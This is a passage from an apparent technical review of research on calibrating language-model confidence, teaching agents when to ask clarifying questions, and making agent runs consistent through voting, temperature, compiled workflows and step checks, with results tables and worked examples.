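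The starting point may be part of the reason. Damani and colleagues' main experiments began with a base model, whereas Xi and colleagues began with a model that had already been post-trained. This kind of reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same question. If all 32 attempts state about 92%, none earns much more for stating a better number, so there is little to reinforce. Damani and colleagues suspect that a model already trained on right-or-wrong rewards is a poor starting point because its answers may vary less. But they reduced such a model's ECE to 0.08 by applying the Brier penalty only to the part of the text that discusses and states confidence.

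The Brier penalty itself was probably not the problem. Xi and colleagues also trained the same Qwen3-14B model with ConfTuner, an existing method that applies a Brier penalty directly to the final stated confidence, without reinforcement learning. ConfTuner reduced ECE from 0.542 to 0.125 on three unfamiliar sets of factual questions.

### Teaching a model to state what a probe finds

For their own method, Xi and colleagues first trained a probe on the model's activations just before it writes its answer, using 10,000 TriviaQA questions. The probe's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than that of stated confidence across four sets of factual questions and two models.

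A probe is no help to a customer who receives only text, so they used it to prepare training data:

1. The model answers each training question 20 times, writing out its reasoning and a confidence.
2. The probe scores each answer.
3. Software replaces the confidence figures in the text with the probe's score and leaves everything else unchanged.
4. A second model rejects texts whose wording no longer fits the number, such as "definitely true" beside 35%.
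5. The base version of the original model learns to imitate 10,000 of the remaining texts.

In one example, the model named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture and stated 85% confidence. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe gave York a score of 0.665, so the training text kept the wrong answer but lowered the stated confidence to 66%.

Xi and colleagues call this self-distillation, because the model learns from its own output. For Qwen3-14B, it cut ECE from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA and from 0.542 to 0.113 on the three unfamiliar sets. AUROC on the unfamiliar sets rose from 0.715 to 0.783, and accuracy improved by about two points. The better calibration came from replacing the original numbers in the training texts. When the researchers left those numbers in, ECE on the unfamiliar sets was still 0.522.

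ConfTuner did almost as well on ECE and had a higher AUROC on the unfamiliar sets, 0.815. However, the confidences it stated within a response were sometimes inconsistent. About a fifth of its responses also gave a confidence during the reasoning, and in 28% of these, that figure differed from the final one by more than 20 points. After self-distillation, this happened in 0.1% of such responses.

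Xi and colleagues found that training a model on its actual success rate on each question, instead of a probe's estimate, doubled ECE on the unfamiliar sets to 0.227, even though the success rates were more accurate labels. Their explanation is that the probe's scores reflect information already in the network, so the model can learn a general link between that information and its confidence. Some differences in success rate have no counterpart in the network's internal values, so the model can only memorise them question by question. In a further experiment that supported this explanation, models trained on labels that followed the probe's ranking reproduced those labels more closely.

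The probe is good at identifying which questions the model can answer but poor at identifying which of several answers to the same question is right, a limitation that matters for agents. For Qwen3-14B, its AUROC over all answers was between 0.71 and 0.95, depending on the question set, but only 0.65 when it compared right and wrong answers to the same question.

The method also leaves models overconfident in mistakes they make consistently. In a multiple-choice test, Xi and colleagues asked each question with its options in four different orders. On questions where the model's usual answer was wrong in every order, training lowered average confidence only from 89% to 69%, although about 94% of the answers were wrong. A model that always reads "Friday" as the 11th might also keep much of its misplaced confidence after training.

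### Adding confidence in the reasoning

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to state two confidence scores, one for its answer (a) and one for its reasoning (r). The reward is the RLCR reward minus a penalty. For a right answer, the penalty is proportional to (a − r)², which discourages high confidence in the answer when confidence in the reasoning is low. For a wrong answer, it is proportional to r².

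They trained three models on mathematics problems and tested them on six unfamiliar sets of factual and reasoning questions. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

| Model | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.54 | 0.16, 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.48, 0.55 | 0.22, 0.66 | 0.17, 0.69 |
| Llama-8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 0.53, 0.52 | 0.28, 0.64 | 0.19, 0.64 |

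The table also supports RLCR, since a second group of researchers found that it roughly halved ECE on all three models. RL-ARC reduced ECE more than RLCR did and lost less accuracy, but it didn't improve AUROC for two of the three models.

Generally lower confidence could explain this pattern, because the extra penalty rewards understating confidence. If both parts of the penalty had a weight of 1, a model would score best by stating 40% confidence in an answer with a 50% chance of being correct. Lowering confidence helps overconfident models on unfamiliar questions, but it could make a cautious model worse. In Lee and Lee's tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the penalty for wrong answers produced the whole improvement in ECE. ECE was 0.15 with that part alone, 0.21 with the other part alone, and 0.20 with neither.

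### Scoring every step against the final outcome

The experiments above all used questions with a single answer. An agent's operator would like to know during a run whether it will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained agents to state the probability of eventual success at every step. The reward for each stated probability c is 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails.

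The agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three simulated environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (online shopping). In the first set of experiments, Hathidara trained the model on recorded runs. The table shows how well different signals predicted success in other recorded runs, measured by AUROC.

| Signal | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
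| Stated confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence, after removing the effect of step number and length | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

Training clearly made stated confidence more informative. But in ALFWorld and TextWorld, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted success better than the trained agent did. An agent can therefore seem to judge its chances well just by lowering its confidence as the run goes on. The last row shows that the trained agents had learned more than this. The WebShop figures are uncertain because the test contained only about 20 steps from successful runs.

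Training did not always beat signals already available. In ALFWorld, the untrained model's token probabilities predicted success better (AUROC 0.741) than the trained agent's stated confidence did. An operator who could access those probabilities might have gained more from using them than from retraining the model. Stated confidence is still useful when a provider returns only text.

#### Training on live runs

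Hathidara then trained agents on their own live runs in ALFWorld, with six attempts at each task and four variants of the reward. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. But Hathidara warns that much of the drop in ECE came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. About 20% of runs succeeded, and because failing runs last longer, successful runs made up only about 5% of all steps. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

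The Brier scores support the warning. Over all steps, the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054. A forecaster that always stated the average success rate would have scored in the same range.

The first three steps are a better test because the step number barely predicts the outcome that early. On these steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. A control agent, which Hathidara trained only to write its confidence in the right format, reached 0.71. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The gains are modest, and each variant had only one training run.

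### Hard tasks and failing attempts

An agent can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell that its current attempt is going wrong. Suppose the travel company repeats two tasks ten times each. The agent books a simple return flight correctly in nine runs and states 90% confidence every time. It books a complicated trip through several cities correctly in two runs and states 20% every time. The agent is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC over all 20 runs is 0.85. But within each task it states the same confidence whether the run succeeds or fails, so its AUROC is 0.5 if we compare only runs of the same task.

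Hathidara measured these two abilities separately in the live ALFWorld runs, using the first three steps. The score for ranking tasks by difficulty rose from 0.83 before training to between 0.85 and 0.90 after it, although only one variant's gain was statistically significant. The score for telling successful from failed attempts at the same task was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it. On tasks directly comparable before and after training, this second score fell slightly for all four variants, but never significantly. Each comparison included only 7 to 13 tasks with both a success and a failure, so it could have missed a small real improvement.

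The trained agents identified hard tasks sooner. At the first step, AUROC over all runs rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. In a separate check at temperature 0, the untrained agent stated exactly 50% confidence at the first step of all 64 tasks.

The training method favours knowledge of how hard a task is. When all six attempts at a task fail, the reward pushes confidence towards 0 at every step of every attempt, which teaches the agent that the task is hard. Only tasks with mixed results can teach it how to tell a failing attempt from a successful one. Hathidara suggests that training needs more contrasts between failing and successful attempts at the same task.

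Within-task AUROC in TextWorld rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the improvement disappeared over whole runs. A control experiment couldn't establish whether the improvement came from the calibration reward or from the agent stating its confidence in a readable format more often. A live test in WebShop was inconclusive because fewer than 2% of runs succeeded.

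The usefulness of the trained confidence therefore depends on the agent's run-to-run variance. If an agent always fails the same tasks, the operator only needs to know which tasks are hard. But if it is equally likely to fail on any task, the operator needs to know whether a particular run is failing, and Hathidara's agents showed little sign of learning to tell.

### Does this reach frontier models?

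The largest model in these experiments had 14 billion parameters. In Hathidara's test at that size, AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, a difference that could be due to chance. The methods also need answers or outcomes that a program can check. To train the travel agent this way, the developer would have to know which Friday each customer meant.

Developers of frontier models treat calibration as a goal. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic counts calibration as part of honesty and defines it as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. The summary reports that the model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty. But a lower rate of invented facts doesn't establish that stated probabilities are accurate, because a model can make fewer errors by declining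 more questions and still state 95% confidence in every answer it gives.

Independent tests give a more direct measure. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had improved more consistently in calibration than in discrimination. RL-ARC also improved calibration without improving discrimination in two of its three models. Outsiders can't tell from such results whether the improvement came from a calibration reward or something else. Finding out would require training the same frontier model with and without that reward and comparing the two versions, including how well each distinguishes failed from successful attempts at the same task.

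## Experiments that teach agents when and what to ask

An agent that correctly estimates only a 60% chance that the customer means the 11th still has to decide whether to ask. Models seldom ask, even when they can recognize that a question is ambiguous. Several research groups have therefore tried to teach them to ask useful questions and avoid needless ones.

### How preference training may discourage questions

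In a common form of post-training, people read a conversation and rank several candidate replies. A rater who compares "Which Friday do you mean?" with a completed booking can't see where the question would have led, so may prefer the booking. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) speculates that this is why models tend to pick one interpretation of an ambiguous request and answer it, but does not measure how raters treat questions.

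One experiment tested a way to judge a clarifying question by what happens after the model asks it. It used factual questions for which annotators had found several acceptable answers, and created one simulated user for each answer. The model asks its clarifying question, each user replies according to what they want to know, and the model then answers each of them. The clarifying question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. A direct answer is scored the same way and wins ties.

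Zhang and colleagues tested whether this kind of judging helps by training models on the same candidate questions in two ways. One used the scores from later answers, and the other used an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons between single replies. The table shows how well the final answers matched what the users wanted, as an F1 score out of 100.

| Base model | Before preference training | Questions judged alone | Questions judged by later answers |
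|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

The result shows that judging a clarifying question alone is a poor way to tell whether it is useful. It doesn't show that raters prefer answers over clarifying questions, because every model in this comparison always asked one. Scores also rose on questions with only one right answer, from 31.0 to 38.3 for Llama2-7B. The simulated users knew the answer they wanted. The researchers rejected replies that contained it, but other replies may have given hints.

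Learning when to ask was harder. A version of Llama2-7B that could either ask or answer chose to ask about 56% of the time and scored 24.3, not much higher than the 21.1 scored by a model that never asked. Its choices matched human labels of ambiguity 54% of the time, compared with 52% for random choices.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the penalty is 10 points for a wrong booking and 1 point for a question. If the more likely of two dates has a 70% chance of being right, booking it brings an average penalty of 0.3 × 10 = 3 points, so the agent should ask. At 95%, the average penalty for booking is only 0.5 points, so the agent should act. The break-even point is 90%. In general, asking is better when (1 − p)L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the more likely reading is right, L is the penalty for a wrong action and c is the penalty for a question.

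This assumes that the reply will settle the matter. If it does so only with probability r, and the agent otherwise books the likelier date, asking is better when r(1 − p)L is greater than c. At 70% confidence, a question that settles the matter one time in four saves 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 units on average, which is less than c. So an agent has to consider what it would ask when deciding whether to ask.

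*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores whole conversations in a similar way. A model earns 1 point for identifying what a simulated user means, and loses points for every token it writes and for unhelpful questions. On ambiguous factual questions, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout both identified the intended meaning about 79% of the time. But GPT-4.1 asked 1.2 questions on average and had a net score of 0.66, while Llama 4 Scout asked 2.1 and had a net score of 0.44.

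Tokens are an imperfect measure of how much effort a question requires from the user. K2-Think V2, a reasoning model, identified the right meaning 74% of the time but scored −4.24, mostly because of the penalty for tokens. A short question would add very little to that penalty, even if the user had to find an old receipt to answer it.

### What prompting alone achieves

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC, a set of questions about company accounts. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with the correct answer. When the prompt required a clarifying question every time, the score fell from 0.31 to 0.18. A prompt that let the model choose whether to ask raised the score to 0.48, but the model asked about 41% of the clear questions and only 33% of the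 ambiguous ones.

Prompted models may also ask questions too vague to help. In one PACIFIC example, the user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, but the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asked for more context, the simulated user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. A model that Li and colleagues trained asked which period the user meant and then gave the right figure.

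Matsnev's more structured attempt prompts the agent for two separate numbers, action confidence and request uncertainty. The agent must ask for clarification when its request uncertainty reaches 0.5. In one test, Matsnev removed details such as colour from about half the tasks in a simulated online shop and ran each method on 100 tasks. The table compares the two-number prompt with a prompt for a single confidence figure.

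| Model | Vague tasks on which it asked, one number | Vague tasks on which it asked, two numbers | Share of its questions that were about vague tasks, two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 9% | 11% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 10% | 70% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30% | 83% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 6% | 51% | 50% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% | 26% | 25% |

An agent that asked at random would ask about half its questions on vague tasks, so only GLM-4.7 clearly did better than chance. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 made GPT-5.1 ask on more of the vague tasks, but still only 13% of them. This suggests that it rated most of the vague requests as clear, and that the threshold wasn't the main problem.

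The longer prompt also seems to distract agents from their tasks. Across five benchmarks and five models, average success was 28.6% with the single confidence figure and 27.0% with the two numbers. For DeepSeek-v3.2-exp on household tasks with missing details, success fell from 54% to 23%. Matsnev noticed that agents spent much of their reasoning debating whether the request was clear, and recommends training them to judge clarity instead of prompting them to do so.

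### Rewarding questions that reveal what the user wants

Information gain measures a question's usefulness by how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about what the user wants. Suppose the travel agent assigns a probability of 70% to the 11th and 95% to a morning departure. The entropy is 0.88 bits for the date and 0.29 bits for the time of day, so a question that settles the date has the higher information gain. "Can you tell me more?" has no information gain if the customer repeats the request.

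However, information gain doesn't account for how serious each mistake is. If getting the date wrong means a loss of 10 units and getting the time of day wrong means a loss of 100, the expected losses are 0.3 × 10 = 3 and 0.05 × 100 = 5. Asking about the time of day is then worth more, even though it should yield less information.

To calculate the expected gain from a question exactly, a developer would have to consider everything the user might want and every reply they might give. During training, though, the developer knows what the simulated user wants and can measure how much the actual reply raised the probability of the right answer.

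#### Separate rewards for the question and the decision to ask

Li and colleagues use this measure in CIGAsk, a form of reinforcement learning. A frozen copy of the model calculates the probability of the right answer with and without the user's reply. The reward for asking the question is 0.3 times the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, kept within fixed limits. If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the reward is 0.3 × ln 3, or about 0.33.

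A separate reward covers the decision to ask. On an ambiguous request, the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. On a clear request, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing for answering directly. Its total reward also includes the word-overlap score of its final answer.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 15,000 PACIFIC questions, with GPT-4o playing the user. They first trained the model to imitate about 1,300 example conversations, but it still never asked a clarifying question. The table shows what each part of the reward added.

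| Training | Answer score | Asked on ambiguous questions | Asked on clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the final answer | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| Final answer and information gain | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Final answer and decision to ask | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| All three rewards (CIGAsk) | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

CIGAsk still asks too often. About 16% of PACIFIC questions are ambiguous, so in 100 questions the model would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, making most of its requests needless. The over-asking seems to depend on the base model, because Gemma-2-9B, trained the same way, asked on 81% of ambiguous questions and only 3% of clear ones, with an answer score of 0.774.

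#### A separate model that asks for the agent

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to agents that use tools in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow a customer-service agent's work in τ-bench and ask the user a question when a tool's result suggests that something is missing. The reward was how much the exchange changed the average log-probability per token of a description of the user's true goal. Staying silent scored 0 and a confusing exchange scored below 0, which discouraged needless questions. The simulated user revealed details only in reply to specific questions, so vague ones received little reward.

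The training data came from 500 retail runs. Deng and colleagues tested the model with five agents, including DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agents' average success rose from 22.8% to 24.2% on retail tasks and from 24.5% to 29.9% on airline tasks, and the model asked 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model with 8 billion parameters asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered success on both retail and airline tasks.

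These gains look small partly because the agents failed for many other reasons. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the trained questioner raised average success from 15.4% to 17.8%. Giving the agent complete instructions raised it only to 18%. Training the questioner on another model's judgments of its questions lowered success to 13.2%, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that judging a question on its own predicts its value poorly.

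Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions an agent could ask. Average success rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at intermediate limits, then levelled off or fell at higher limits.

### Which missing details matter in software tasks

A bug report may lack several details at once, so a coding agent has to choose which to ask about. Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed different kinds of information from bug reports and ran an agent based on Seed OSS 36B on 700 of the shortened reports. The agent fixed 23.7% of the bugs, compared with 43.8% when the reports were complete.

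They estimated the influence of each kind of detail using Shapley values, which divide credit for a result among factors by averaging what each adds to different combinations of the others. The table compares these estimates with the questions asked by GPT-5 and a model trained by Vijayvargiya and colleagues.

| Missing detail | Share of estimated influence | Share of GPT-5's questions | Share of the trained model's questions |
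|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong, such as an error message | 34% | 10% | 26% |
| How to implement the fix | 18% | 16% | 12% |
| Software version and environment | 16% | 20% | 16% |
| Steps to reproduce the bug | 14% | 30% | 20% |
| What should have happened | 11% | 22% | 17% |
| Outside references | 7% | 2% | 6% |

Error messages may matter most because they often point to the part of the code that failed. But the estimates' confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking could change in a larger sample.

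The trained model was Qwen3-8B. Its reward had four equal parts, which favoured questions that were not already answered in the report, specific to the report, answerable by the user, and about influential details. A set of questions that failed one check received no reward for the later ones, so the model couldn't make up for redundant questions with relevant ones.

The coding agent fixed 36.8% of 250 bugs with answers to the trained model's questions and 35.6% with answers to GPT-5's, a difference of only three bugs. But the trained model asked fewer questions, 3.0 per report compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. For a bug that put unwanted spaces in a PDF, the trained model asked for screenshots, while GPT-5 asked about the spacing commands in an intermediate file. On another report, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, and the trained model asked no questions.

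Without the reward for influential details, success fell to 32.0%. Without the reward for answerable questions, it fell to 24.4%, little better than the 22.4% the agent achieved without asking questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions hurt performance by cluttering the agent's input. However, the measured share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too little to explain such a large drop in success. GPT-5 nano's questions were answerable just as rarely, yet they raised success to 29.6%.

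### Unfamiliar tasks and unhelpful users

Deng and colleagues' model improved results more on airline tasks, which it had never seen, than on retail tasks. But the airline gain was 5.4 points on 50 tasks, or fewer than three extra successes per agent. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained the most, rising from 30% to 42%, but the untrained questioner had already raised it to 40%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested their model on code from projects that weren't in its training data, which is encouraging for other software work but doesn't show whether the skill extends beyond software.

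CIGAsk also improved results on two other sets of ambiguous questions, but only after Li and colleagues retrained the model on each. They then tested the version trained on PACIFIC, without retraining, on two sets of general questions. It answered about as accurately as before training and asked for clarification on 5.6% of TriviaQA questions and 9.4% of NQ Open questions. Li and colleagues see these low rates as a sign of restraint. However, Zhang and colleagues note that annotators classed about 56% of NQ Open questions as ambiguous, so the model may have missed most of the ambiguity.

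These methods also depend on users who give accurate replies. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model as the simulated user, only one of the eight replies they checked matched the user's intended meaning. The model trained with this simulated user asked for clarification on just 46% of ambiguous questions, and its answer score fell to 0.677. A 7-billion-parameter simulated user gave accurate replies in all eight cases and worked almost as well as GPT-4o.

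Ta and colleagues tested untrained models with users who gave vague or contradictory replies. Qwen 3.5 Flash asked an average of 1.1 questions with cooperative users, 2.0 with vague ones and 2.3 with contradictory ones, while its success rate fell from 71% to 67%. Llama 4 Maverick's success rate stayed at about 77%, but it also needed more questions. Under the cost rule, an agent should often stop asking after an unhelpful reply, because the next question is less likely to resolve the ambiguity.

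### How people respond to being asked

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied how answering questions affects a person's behaviour afterwards, which simulated users can't show. In the study, 180 people made imaginary decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half of them answered two questions about their preferences before they saw the assistant's recommendation. The researchers had chosen the questions in advance from candidates that GPT-5 generated, and had also prepared the recommendations, two thirds of which broke one of the stated requirements.

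People found the questions useful, and few thought answering them took much effort. Those who answered questions rated their satisfaction with the assistant 5.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.9 among those who didn't. But they spent less time reviewing the recommendation, 55 seconds instead of 81, and accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group.

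People missed mistakes most often in the parts of the decision that the questions had covered, accepting 60% of the recommendations with a mistake there, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. In one scenario, the assistant asked whether the user wanted to install a smart lock themselves. It then recommended a lock that suited this preference but would arrive after the user's deadline.

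Zheng and colleagues suggest that people feel a topic is settled once they have answered a question about it, or that a recommendation matching their stated preference seems more carefully considered. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

This gives asking a hidden drawback. Suppose a fifth of an agent's plans still contain a mistake after it has asked its question, and each mistake the user misses carries a penalty of 10 units. If asking raises the share of mistakes that users miss by 13 percentage points, the question adds an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.13 × 10 = 0.26 units. None of the training rewards described above include this penalty, because their simulated users answer questions but don't check the agent's final work.

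## Trials of methods for making runs agree

Batch-invariant inference removes only the variation that comes from rounding. Developers have also tried to make runs agree by changing how they use or train the model. Any of these methods can make an agent repeat a mistake more consistently, so a useful trial measures accuracy as well as agreement.

### Voting over several answers

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 70% of tries, and the tries are independent. The majority of five tries is right if three, four or five of them are right. These outcomes have probabilities of 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the majority is right 84% of the time. Voting also makes the result more repeatable. Two single answers agree 58% of the time, and two majority votes of five tries each agree 73% of the time.

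If the model is right in only 30% of tries, voting lowers its accuracy to 16%. The results of two votes still agree 73% of the time, so an operator who measured only agreement would see it improve by the same amount in both cases.

| Chance that one try is right | Majority of five is right | Two such votes agree | At least one of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 73% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 97% |
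| 70% | 84% | 73% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 99% | 98% | Almost 100% |

When a question has more than two possible answers, a vote over many runs returns the model's most common answer, so it helps only if that answer is right. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting makes a right answer less likely. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B each answered 198 graduate-level science questions at least 64 times. Compared with a single answer, a vote over 64 answers raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. But it lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama.

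Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions, because a few large gains can outweigh many smaller losses. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time on six questions, where one wrong answer is more common than the right one, and 60% of the time on four others. Its average accuracy is 36%. Taking the most common answer from a very large number of runs gets the six wrong and the four right, which raises the average to 40%.

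#### Shared errors

If an agent solves the same seven tasks in ten on every try, voting leaves its score at 70%. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for tries whose errors are only partly correlated. If the average correlation between the errors of N tries is ρ, the tries are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. At a correlation of 0.3, eight tries are worth 2.6 votes, and no number of tries is worth more than 3.3. Telling each try to use a different strategy, to make the errors less similar, did not help on competition mathematics.

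Different models also share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Shared errors may not fully explain why the vote did worse than the best model, because the weakest models' votes counted as much as the strongest models' votes.

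*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an early result in which voting raised accuracy on GSM8K by 17.9 points, and later work in which the benefit shrank as models became more accurate on a single try. Agents seem to gain much less. In Mehta's tests, voting over three whole runs tripled the cost and raised accuracy by 2.0 points for Llama 3.1 70B and by less than one point for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Mehta attributes the small gains to early wrong actions that commit the agent to a wrong path. Answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy more than voting did, though only slightly for Gemini, but it left many questions unanswered.

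#### Why an agent can't put a purchase to a vote

Voting works only when the operator can discard the extra runs. If the travel agent books a trip five times, the customer gets five tickets, and voting does not cancel the extra four. Yagubyan mentions duplicate emails and conflicting calendar entries as similar dangers. The runs also stop being independent, because the first may book the last cheap seat. Mehta avoided this problem because the agents only searched and read a fixed set of documents.

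The operator could instead run the agent five times in a copy of the booking system, or have it draft five bookings without sending them. Software would then send the winning booking once. But a copy may not match the live system, and a draft can't show how an airline would respond.

### Lower temperature

Lowering the temperature is free and usually makes output more consistent, but it has much less effect on accuracy. *LLM4Trust* (2026) ran each model five times at each setting and found more consistent output at lower temperatures, but no clear link between temperature and accuracy. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature 0 gave the highest accuracy in 60% of them and a higher temperature did in 40%, mostly by small margins.

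Mehta found the same pattern in agents on a set of only 20 questions. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 reduced the average number of different action sequences in five runs from 3.3 to 2.3 for Llama and from 1.7 to 1.0 for Claude. Accuracy changed by at most two points for each of the four models. The effect may differ on longer tasks, since temperature 0 did not make scores steadier in Bjarnason and colleagues' tests on software repair.

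Providers are also withdrawing the temperature setting, so operators of the affected models need another way to reduce variation. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0, because lower values may cause loops or worse reasoning. According to the software developer Schmalbach, Google says that Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the setting and that future generations will reject requests that include it. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores it too.

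### Fixed workflows and generated code

If a company handles the same kind of request every day, a model can write the procedure once and ordinary software can carry it out. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, using AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. An agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first did three kinds of task, such as moving a wake-up alarm and switching off the others. The same model then turned records of its successful runs into a workflow in which each step runs code, asks a model to choose from a fixed list, or lets a model write freely.

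The final workflows needed no free writing and at most two choices per run. They succeeded on all 30 new cases, while the agent succeeded on 29. The median cost per run fell from $0.0023 to $0.00002, and the median time from 46 seconds to 0.6. Each workflow recovered the cost of the original runs and of writing it within 31 to 50 uses.

The new cases contained new data but no new kinds of instruction, so they tested only part of what a company would need. García-Carrasco and colleagues also ran each case only once, so the trial doesn't measure consistency directly. However, one of the three workflows made no model calls, so the model could not cause differences between runs of that workflow.

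A fixed workflow can also repeat a mistake every time it runs. When the model wrote workflows from only one example run, the alarm workflow solved four of ten new cases and another workflow solved two. With three examples, both solved all ten. With only one, the model had treated details of that run as part of the procedure, much as a workflow written from one booking for the 11th might book the 11th for everyone.

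*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests generated code before anyone uses it. The code must pass a security scan and a syntax check, run successfully on test cases, and give the right output on examples with known answers. Code written by Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96% of 400 tasks that required choosing a function and filling in its arguments, with no model calls during use. After about 17 uses, the code had saved as many tokens as the 9,600 it took to write.

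Messier work, such as reading invoices with badly scanned text, still needs a model. For this task, Trooskens and colleagues kept the order of steps in code and called the model to extract the fields. This was as accurate on the main fields as using the model directly, at 80%, but the extracted values can still vary between runs.

### Checks and retries

A less drastic approach keeps the agent but restricts each step. In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) fixed the order of the steps, allowed one tool per step, checked the format of every result and retried a limited number of times before stopping the run. Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B each did a loan-loss calculation and a contract-classification task 100 times with each version of the setup. The table shows the share of runs whose complete record matched the most common record. The last version also checked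 the agent's plan against a fixed format before allowing any tool use.

| Task and model | No restrictions | Fixed steps, checks and retries | The same, with a checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses, Qwen | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract clauses, Qwen | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loan losses, Gemma | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract clauses, Gemma | 56% | 38% | 100% |

The improvement is smaller than it looks. Tools and final results were already nearly identical from run to run without restrictions, and at least 97% of runs succeeded. Most of the measured differences were in the wording of the plan, such as "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another. The last version recorded a standard form of the plan instead of the model's own words, which guaranteed agreement on wording. This version used about 15% to 17% fewer tokens than the unrestricted agent. With it, Qwen finished 14%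 to 25% faster, but Gemma took 41% to 47% longer, probably because its plans needed more retries.

How much retries help depends on what share of errors the check catches. Suppose an agent gets a step right 70% of the time, its tries are independent, and the check never rejects a right result. If the check catches every error, the agent succeeds within three tries 97% of the time. If the check catches only half, the agent succeeds 82% of the time, and nearly all the remaining runs contain an error that the check missed.

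A format check on a tool's arguments can reject the word "Friday" in a date field, but it would accept either the 11th or the 18th. García-Carrasco and colleagues describe a stricter system, TraceCompiler, that traces where each argument came from. It does not turn a task into a workflow if it can't determine what an irreversible action should do.

Yagubyan suggests comparing an agent's first two tool calls with those of a reference run and, if they differ, retrying or asking a person to review. The comparison ignores the calls' arguments, so it would miss a wrong date. In Yagubyan's tests, 60% of differences between runs began in the first two steps, but most of those runs were only a few steps long. Mehta found that agreement at the second step was little better than chance at predicting whether the majority answer would be right (AUROC 0.49 to 0.60).

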